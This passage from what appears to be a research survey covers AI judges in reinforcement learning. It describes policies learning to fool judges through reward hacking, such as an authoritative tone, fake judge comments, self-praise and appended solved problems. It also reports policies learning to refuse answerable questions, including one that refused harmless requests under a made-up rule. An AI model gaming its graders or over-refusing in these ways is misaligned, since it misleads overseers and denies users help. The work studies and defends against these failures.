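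Rad and colleagues show that, in this model, the outcome depends on the sign of $J$. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however noisy the judge is. When it is zero, the policy drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. They added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was above about zero and fell when it was below.

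In real training runs, slower learning can mean a worse final policy, because the budget is limited and there is often a KL penalty. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

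A teacher's mistakes aren't random, though. In another experiment in the survey, Zhu and Kang used models' own wrong answers as training labels. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random noise failed on these labels, even with the true error rates.

A judge can also have a high average $J$ over all the training questions but a negative $J$ on a small category of them. Since the theory describes each question separately, it predicts that the policy will get worse on that category while improving elsewhere.

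Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors with a pattern by deliberately corrupting a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected right answers written in a common format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally. When it rejected everything in English, a Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese. (Wrongly accepting answers that contained a certain word could do far more damage, because the policy learned to produce the word.)

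A policy can change its format or language to avoid a false rejection, but it can't change the question's subject. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing there. That is fairly harmless if the policy has to answer, but a serious problem if it can get reward by declining.

### Training a policy to say "I don't know"

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance studied this situation in 814 training runs. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run trained the policy for 120 steps on 750 questions, using GRPO with a KL penalty.

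The graders included an answer key and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each judge received the question and the policy's answer, but not the reference answer, and gave a probability that the policy was right. Yue and Vance also used a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and one that was given the correct answer. To find out what caused each effect, they built more graders with errors they placed by hand.

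A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to other questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy it trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The policy had memorised each rewarded mistake as the answer to one question.

The table compares several kinds of grading error. It gives the effect on new questions as a percentage of the effect on training questions.

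| What the grader did | Effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarded wrong answers chosen at random | 1% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges would reject | 9% |
| Rewarded long answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A teacher's error spreads to new questions if the policy can recognise when the error applies. The policy can always see the length of an answer and the subject of a question, so it can reuse a rule based on either. If the teacher wrongly accepts one particular answer, the policy learns nothing it can apply to other questions.

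The same reasoning applies to a grader's correct knowledge. Policies trained with the answer key chose which new questions to answer no better than the untrained policy did when it sampled 32 answers and declined where they disagreed. Yue and Vance estimate that the best graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions. The reward can only favour answers that the policy already produces, and the policy has to answer new questions without the grader.

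### How eleven rejections removed a category

A judge's doubt about a whole category did spread. Yue and Vance wrote 270 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and 65 about the capitals of present-day states. None of these questions appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the present-day ones.

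The training set contained 17 questions about former-state capitals, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. The strictest version of the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training with this judge, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, but for only about 1% of the present-day ones.

GRPO can strongly reinforce refusals when the judge wrongly rejects correct answers. Suppose seven of eight rollouts correctly answer "Rome" and the judge rejects them all, while the eighth says "I don't know" and earns a reward of 0.5. The refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, and each correct answer gets −0.38.

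When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", so that the trained Llama model had to answer, it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had previously refused to give. Training had changed whether the model answered but left most of its knowledge of the capitals in place.

Some of the loss came from strictness alone. For comparison, Yue and Vance trained policies with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough that the policies declined as many questions as those trained with the judge. Llama then refused 50% of the questions about the capitals of former states, and Qwen refused 19%. When trained with the judge, they refused 98% and 82%.

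To isolate the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections into a fixed table and changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers. Llama refused 31% of the test questions about former-state capitals when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. Qwen's refusals rose from 15% to 76%.

The result was even clearer with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the 12 answers were accepted and 90% when they were rejected. There were only three runs of each kind, but the ranges were far apart (0–13% and 79–100%).

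The trained policy also treated former and present-day states more differently than its judge did. For example, among the capitals that Llama got right, the OLMo judge rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones, while the policy trained with it refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones.

The effect extended beyond capitals. On a fresh set of questions, Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly in nearly every sample. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

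### Why a good ranking doesn't prevent it

The judge could recognize a correct answer about a former state. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold for acceptance was 0.98 by then.

Yue and Vance raised the threshold because, at the usual 0.5, the judge accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers to the training questions. This gave the policy little incentive to say "I don't know". The table shows how Llama's results changed as they made the judge stricter. The score is the training reward recalculated with the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

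| Threshold | Answers accepted | Former-state training answers rejected, of 12 | Wrong answers per 100 new questions | Score | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 2 | 18 | 81.7 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 6 | 6 | 81.0 | 42% |
| 0.94 | 49% | 8 | 2 | 74.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 37% | 11 | under 1 | 69.0 | 98% |

A strict threshold forces even a perfect judge to reject some right answers. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least $1 - A/\rho$ of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers to the training questions were right, and the Qwen judge accepted 37% of all answers, so it had to reject at least about 55% of the right ones. It rejected 56% of them and accepted only 2% of the wrong answers, so it separated right from wrong very well at that threshold. However, the right answers it rejected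 were concentrated in a few categories.

AUC doesn't show whether a judge will reject a whole category of right answers at a given threshold. Suppose a judge gives 0.99 to every right answer about a present-day state, 0.96 to every right answer about a former state, and 0.30 to every wrong answer. Its AUC is 1, and it makes no mistakes with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.98 it rejects every right answer about a former state.

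Using the probability itself as the reward might avoid this failure, because a reward of 0.96 for "Rome" is still higher than 0.5 for declining. Yue and Vance's results don't test this, because their judges gave only accept-or-reject verdicts. They also tried leaving the threshold at 0.5 and raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85, after removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This avoided the extra loss of former-state capitals, but the Qwen policy still gave wrong answers to 33% of new questions, compared with 16% when trained with the answer key and the same reward for declining.

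### Why the usual measurements missed it

The second row of the table is the most worrying, because a developer might well choose that threshold. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, it cut wrong answers by two thirds and lowered the score by less than a point. A developer who looked only at those two numbers would not see that Llama had stopped answering 42% of the questions it could answer about former states.

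The category was too small to affect the average much. Only 11 of the 750 questions in the ordinary test set asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew. Each unnecessary refusal lowers the reward by half a point, so refusing all 11 would reduce the score by about 0.7 on the 100-point scale.

The problem couldn't be detected from the total number of refusals either, because the judges had shifted refusals into certain categories without increasing the total. Across the three question sets, policies trained with the strictest judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with an estimated 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall rate of declining.

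### Why a vote of five judges didn't help

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes, but these judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges in the comparison also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of all five judges, with the panel set to be as strict as the strictest single judges. The panel rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama, and the trained policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before training.

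The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could have used a looser threshold. Its AUC for Llama's answers was 0.90, compared with 0.82–0.87 for single judges. When it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middling threshold, it rejected only two and four of the 12 answers, while they rejected between four and eight. Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with this looser panel, which might do better.

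Judges share errors on other tasks too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

A human-made answer key can cause similar damage. On one of Yue and Vance's three question sets, the key listed too few acceptable wordings and so rejected more than a third of the right answers. These rejections occurred across all kinds of questions, so the policies learned to decline questions in general. Llama answered "I don't know" to 70% of new questions, and Qwen did so for all of them in four of six runs.

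### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from short factual questions, and both of the lost categories came from one question set. The policies were small, and most runs offered a fixed reward of 0.5 for declining. Many mathematics recipes offer no such reward, so a judge's low confidence would not encourage the policy to decline. Without the KL penalty, Llama's accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% in two runs with a lenient judge, so the finding that the policy keeps its knowledge may not hold for other recipes.

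The size of the effect is uncertain at the moderate threshold that a developer might choose. The 42% is an average of five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%, and Llama lost only 3% and 7% of the former-state capitals with two of the four judges tested at that threshold. Yue and Vance also tried to extend the study to open-ended requests, but they trained no policy because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate in any category, which left nothing to test.

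### Checking the judge by category

A developer can check for this problem before training. Yue and Vance recommend collecting known-correct answers from the untrained policy, scoring them with the judge at the intended threshold, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. The policy is likely to give up on any kind of question for which the judge rejects most of the correct answers.

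This doesn't take many answers. A judge that accepts 90% of the right answers in a category would reject four or more out of 12 right answers less than 3% of the time, so four rejections would be a clear warning. In the strict version of the experiment, four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse to answer 85% of the questions about capitals.

Without labels, the developer can treat the answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time as correct. For Llama, 92% of the answers that appeared in at least 31 of 32 samples were right. Counting how often the teacher rejected these answers ranked the question types in almost the same order as the count based on labels. This method would miss any question type on which the policy is also confidently wrong.

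The categories also have to be narrow. Of the ten question types that Yue and Vance compared for Llama, capital questions had the lowest rejection rate because most were about familiar countries, and this average hid the rejections of questions about former states. The count also predicted later refusals poorly at the moderate threshold, with a rank correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.65 at the strictest. A developer should therefore repeat the breakdown after training by counting, in each category, how many questions the policy used to answer correctly but now declines.

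## When does the policy learn to fool the teacher?

A judge that rejects right answers can teach a policy to decline whole categories of question. A judge that accepts wrong answers causes a different problem, because the policy can raise its reward by writing more of them. This is reward hacking, a rise in the reward that comes from flaws in the scoring and not from better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ into three parts:

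$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's true quality and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The bias $B$ is any consistent preference for something other than quality, such as a confident tone. In reward hacking, the average bias rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls.

Which part rises depends on how the rollouts differ from one another. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, treat each update as raising a response's probability in proportion to its advantage. Average quality then changes in proportion to the covariance between quality and score. Substituting the three-part score gives

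$$\Delta r_{\text{true}} \propto \mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{true}}) + \mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, B), \qquad \Delta B \propto \mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, B)$$

The variances and covariance are taken over rollouts for the same question. The noise drops out because it is unrelated to the other two parts, so averaging over more teacher calls doesn't change which of those two parts rises faster.

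Suppose that early in training the variance of quality is 0.04, the variance of bias is 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Quality then rises four times as fast as bias. Later, when the policy has learned most of what it can, the variance of quality has fallen to 0.01 and the variance of bias has grown to 0.04. The responses that the judge overrates now tend to be worse, so the covariance between quality and bias is −0.015. Bias now rises by 0.025 while quality falls by 0.005, but the developer sees only the sum of the two changes, which is still positive.

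In this example the reward first helps and then hurts. Ye and Benton saw the same pattern when Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and a copy of the same model graded them. A stronger model's scores for the stories rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. Other runs have no helpful phase because the judge already accepts many wrong answers before training, and the policy starts exploiting them almost immediately. A developer can limit the damage by stopping in time only if the run has a helpful phase.

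### A judge's score as the only reward

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the second pattern in grade-school mathematics. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions and then with GRPO on other GSM8K problems. A frozen judge read each problem and solution but not the reference answer, and the reward was its calibrated probability of "Yes". The runs used no KL penalty and lasted 150 to 250 steps.

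The table shows some of the results. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. Accuracy was measured on 200 held-out problems.

| Reward | Policy | Judge's AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-7B judge | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.33 → 0.21 |
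| Llama-3.1-8B judge | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| True answers | 0.5B | – | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| True answers | 1.5B | – | – | 0.61 → 0.65 |

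With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, and none gained more than 0.04 in mean accuracy at any point in training.

The wrong answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary solutions. In one, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored it 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 went wrong in the plan and 54 in the arithmetic. They weren't padded either, since in nearly every combination they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judge rejected. (Some judges in other experiments have paid for empty text.)

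Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less deeply. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and how deeply it was fooled was −0.69, and within each model family the larger judge was fooled less. But AUC is only a rough guide. The Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge started with almost the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, yet they ended up accepting 76% and 86% of its wrong answers, respectively.

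Wang also asked whether how soon a policy learns to fool the judge depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, yet the smaller policy passed a fixed level of fooling after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the larger one. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but 12 combinations are too few to settle the question.

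The runs that used true answers for the reward help explain the flat accuracy. On 500 test problems, the larger policy gained 0.054 in these runs, so its lack of progress with the judge was due to the judge's reward. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which is too little to distinguish from chance, so it learned almost nothing in 150 steps even with a perfect reward. But its accuracy held steady with true answers, so the judges must have caused the falls to 0.25 and 0.09.

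### Why accuracy seemed to rise during training

Accuracy on the training rollouts rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. For the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge, it went from 0.24 to a peak of 0.39. The increase came mostly from a change in how the policy samples rather than from learning.

During training, the policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities, but in the held-out test it always takes the most probable word. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. The held-out test will probably count this question as solved. If training then raises the share of correct answers to 80%, accuracy on sampled rollouts doubles, but the held-out result stays the same because the question already counted as solved.

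Wang checked this by testing policies saved after 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, both by sampling words and by taking the most probable ones. Sampled accuracy had risen by 0.13 for the smaller policy and 0.23 for the larger one. Accuracy with the most probable words had changed by 0.004 and 0.035, both within the margin of error. Most of the sampled gain came from problems that the policy already solved when it took the most probable words.

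Training on true answers also sharpened sampling at that stage, so sharper sampling isn't a sign that the policy is fooling the teacher. It can even be useful if people will use the model with random sampling. But gains in sampled accuracy can therefore overstate what a policy has learned. This could apply to Shen and colleagues' AIME results, which averaged 32 attempts at each problem.

### Why other experiments found gains

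Shen and colleagues got real improvements from a very similar single-token reward, and the judge in Chen and colleagues' *JURY-RL* kept 82% to 86% of the gain from true answers. Several differences could explain why Wang's results were different.

First, Wang's recipe produced only small gains even with a perfect reward. A judge that preserved 85% of the larger policy's gain of 0.054 would have raised accuracy by about 0.046, which would have been easy to miss because the standard error on 200 problems is about 0.034. In *JURY-RL*, by contrast, rewards based on true answers raised the smallest policy's average from 24% to 36%. Wang's finding that accuracy fell with weak judges is therefore more informative than the finding that it didn't rise with strong ones.

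Judge size probably matters too. Wang's judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and the clearest losses came with the smallest. Wang, Hao and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter judge to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on health conversations. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, though its score on a separate writing benchmark fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1. However, Shen and colleagues' main judge wasn't much bigger than Wang's best one. It ranked 88% of GSM8K pairs correctly, and Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89, so the two were probably about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones before training.

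Labelled questions are a more likely explanation for some of the runs. Shen and colleagues saw sudden collapses with the judge alone, and found that mixing in labelled questions prevented them. Wang used labels to prepare the policies and calibrate the judges, but not in the reward. Wang also used no KL penalty, so the policies could drift towards whatever the judge accepted, although a penalty might only have slowed the drift.

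Wang's runs were short and the policies fooled their judges, so the length of training can't be the whole explanation. Longer runs give a policy more time to learn the task, but also more time to find flaws in the judge that a short experiment would miss.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason in writing with judges that give a score immediately. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the ground truth. It scored about 164,000 responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for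 up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended with a perfect score from their own judge, while the large model's scores for them rose and then dropped sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop, but neither they nor an added KL penalty prevented it.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges seemed to avoid the problem. Their scores from the large model kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, placing it ahead of Gemini 2.5.

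Liu and colleagues then read roughly 100 of the policy's responses. The policy was consistently refusing harmless requests on the basis of a rule it had made up, then adding text that praised the refusal. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to warn it about this behaviour, but the model still gave the responses high scores.

The reasoning judges evidently shared a weakness with the model that Liu and colleagues used to check them, probably because they had learned to imitate its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without examples of that reasoning produced the same rise and fall as the non-reasoning judges. An ordinary test of the judges did not reveal any of this, because a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the large model about equally well (87.8 and 85.9 out of 100).

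This result makes it hard to trust any evaluation in which one model grades another, including those behind several of the successes with open-ended tasks. A developer who looked only at the scores from gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would have concluded that training had gone extremely well, but reading a few dozen responses would have been enough to find the problem.

### Predicting which flaw the policy will find

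A judge may have many flaws, but training can reinforce only those that the policy happens to hit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which one a policy will exploit first. For each kind of worthless response, they measure how often the untrained policy writes it, $p$, and how often the judge accepts it, $f$. With $N$ rollouts per step, the expected number of rewarded examples is

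$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Suppose there are 256 rollouts per step. If the policy writes one kind of worthless response 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those responses, the exposure is about 6.1. If it writes another kind 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90%, the exposure is only 0.7. The policy should find the first flaw sooner, even though the second fools the judge more easily.

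Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that could see the reference answer. They put 14 kinds of worthless response into the policy's fine-tuning data in varying amounts, then trained it with GRPO. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In four further runs, they blocked one flaw with a fixed rule and predicted which one the policy would exploit first instead, and were right in three. Blocking the flaw that had come first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, so patching flaws one at a time helps little.

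All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a worthless response that the teacher accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this advantage is 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The method covers only flaws that someone has thought to list. Before any examples were planted, 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses had any of the 14 kinds of flaw, and three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The fluent wrong solutions in Wang's experiments would be much harder to list.

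Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added subtler biases to the judge to study their effects. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of open-ended tasks, rewarding it with a 27-billion-parameter judge's score against a list of criteria. The reward also included a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed layout or a response that praised itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task set.

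The policy took between 68 and 478 steps to find a feature, depending on whether the feature tended to appear in good responses early in training. When the feature was about equally common in good and bad responses, the policy found it within about 120 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to find it. This fits the covariance term in the equations above. If a feature tends to appear in good responses, rewarding quality also makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

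### Detecting it from the training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues could use the same experiments to test detectors, because they knew roughly when each policy had started to exploit the bonus. Their detector is an AI agent that reads the prompts, responses, scores and grading criteria from the training logs, but doesn't know what the planted feature is. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the policy has started doing, and counts how often the policy does it at different steps. If the evidence doesn't support any of its guesses, it raises no alarm.

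The best version found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected the hacking every time but were less accurate about when it began. Simple monitors that checked each step separately missed it in three runs, which makes sense because one cheerful response looks harmless and the trend is visible only across many steps.

The comparison included only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted feature that a program or a reader could count. An agent would have more trouble with Wang's policies, whose late responses differed from early ones mainly in having more mistakes that the judge missed. The agent would have to check the mathematics to find those mistakes.

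### Would a stronger judge help?

A policy usually takes longer to fool a stronger judge, but the stronger judge may still accept answers that the policy learned to write while training against a weaker one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to GSM8K problems to prefer those accepted by a judge, which was a copy of the same model. The policy solved only about 20% of the problems because its short answer format left little room for reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at 0.20.

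Zhou then showed the policy's answers to judges not used in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Three judges from different model families all accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time before training and 55% afterwards. Both final rates were higher when those three judges were used as the reward. By the end of that training, all three accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, and the 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 85%.

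Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the solution worked far better than using a larger judge. When Zhou told the original judge to recompute the answer before deciding, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write its answer down first, it accepted about 1%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it had been capable of spotting the errors but had followed the solution it was given.

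A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-accept rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This guarantee weakens as the problems get harder for the judge. On programming tasks, writing its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

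Zhou also tried the extreme version, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, as a training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve. There was little to gain, since training on true answers with this recipe raised accuracy by only 0.03. Because the method relies on the teacher's own answer to the question, it doesn't suit most open-ended tasks.

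### Adding a critic

When the judge can't solve the problem itself, a second model can point out mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of "correct" verdicts. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. If the solution's reward was $r$, the critic's was $1 - r$.

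Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 0.726 and then fell as the reward kept rising, despite the averaging over eight verdicts. The policy learned to adopt an authoritative tone and to add comments written as if by the judge, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 0.747 and stayed close to that level. Training on true answers reached 0.773, so debate with the critic closed 45% of the gap between that and the peak without the critic.

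The peak is only two percentage points higher. The stability is more valuable, because a developer without labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked and will probably train past it.

Debate has its own weaknesses. In early experiments, the critic won almost every argument by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. The limit kept the debate balanced but also restricted how well the critic could explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic often invented mistakes and the judge accepted them. Letting the policy reply to the critic fixed much of this problem. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. The experiment used mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific false step, and an argument about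 the quality of a story may be much harder to settle.

### Stopping early and asking an expert

A developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop training early, because the reward usually keeps rising. Evidence that the judge is being fooled isn't a reliable signal either. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs with judges, the fooling passed the lower of two thresholds before accuracy on the training rollouts peaked.

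Ye and Benton measured how much early stopping can achieve when an expert is available. In one experiment Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in the other Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment. Each policy trained against a judge based on the same model as the policy. A stronger Claude model served as the expert and checked the policy's work every 50 to 100 steps, so that training could stop when quality fell. For the stories, this achieved 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, and for the plans it achieved 39%.

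Besides helping decide when to stop, the expert can provide assessments for retraining the judge. Ye and Benton fine-tuned the judge on the expert's written assessments, trained the policy against it for a few hundred steps, collected new assessments of the policy's latest work, and repeated the process. For the stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of the improvement with three times fewer. For the research plans, it achieved all of the improvement with ten times fewer. Fresh assessments help because they cover the responses that the policy has recently learned to write, including those that the judge has started to overrate.

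The written comments mattered a great deal. When the judge was trained on the same number of assessments but only on their scores, the policy started getting worse within 200 steps of every judge update. Putting the expert's comments into the judge's prompt, without fine-tuning, achieved at most 35% of the possible improvement.

These savings still leave a lot of work for an expert. The smallest fine-tuning schedule began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 every 500 steps, which is feasible if the expert is a strong model but expensive if the experts are doctors or lawyers. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. They measured success with the same expert that had taught the judge, so they could have missed a blind spot like gpt-oss-120b's.

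## What happens when the policy is its own teacher?

A developer can reward the policy for its own confidence instead of using a separate teacher. Any improvement then has to come from knowledge the policy already has. This makes self-teaching a useful baseline, because a separate teacher is worth using only if it does better.

The confidence can come from a frozen copy of the starting model or from the current policy. A frozen copy always gives the same response the same reward. When the current policy is the teacher, every update also changes the teacher, so an update that makes the policy more confident can raise its next reward even if its answers haven't improved.

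### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the current policy's majority answer as the pseudo-label. If the policy's $N$ answers to a question are $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\Big[a_i = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a]\Big]$$

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. The policy sampled 64 responses for each vote and trained on 32 of them.

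Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. On MATH-500, it performed about as well as a policy trained on the true answers to the same questions. Its single answers also became more accurate than the starting model's majority vote over 64 answers, which might have been expected to be the upper limit.

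At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If the true answer is 7 and the vote picks 9, rollouts that answer 3 or 4 still correctly get a reward of zero. Few wrong rollouts earned a reward because the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers.

This doesn't fully explain why training works, because the few errors occur where they do the most harm. Like any wrong pseudo-label, they make the rollouts that match them more likely and the correct ones less likely.

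### Rewarding self-certainty

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, scores the policy's certainty about each next token. For a vocabulary $V$ of $|V|$ tokens, the reward is

$$\text{self-certainty}(q,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\;\pi_\theta(v \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

The score is zero when the policy gives every token the same probability, and it grows as the policy pushes some tokens' probabilities toward zero. With a two-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.51, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The formula doesn't need a final answer, so it also works for code and essays.

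The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, in percent, after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench tests programming, which none of these runs included in training.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, the majority answer was about as good a reward as the true answer, and self-certainty was slightly worse. Self-certainty was the only reward that made the policy better at programming.

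In one experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty score. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to raise the score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy computed the score, so freezing the teacher doesn't by itself make the reward safer.
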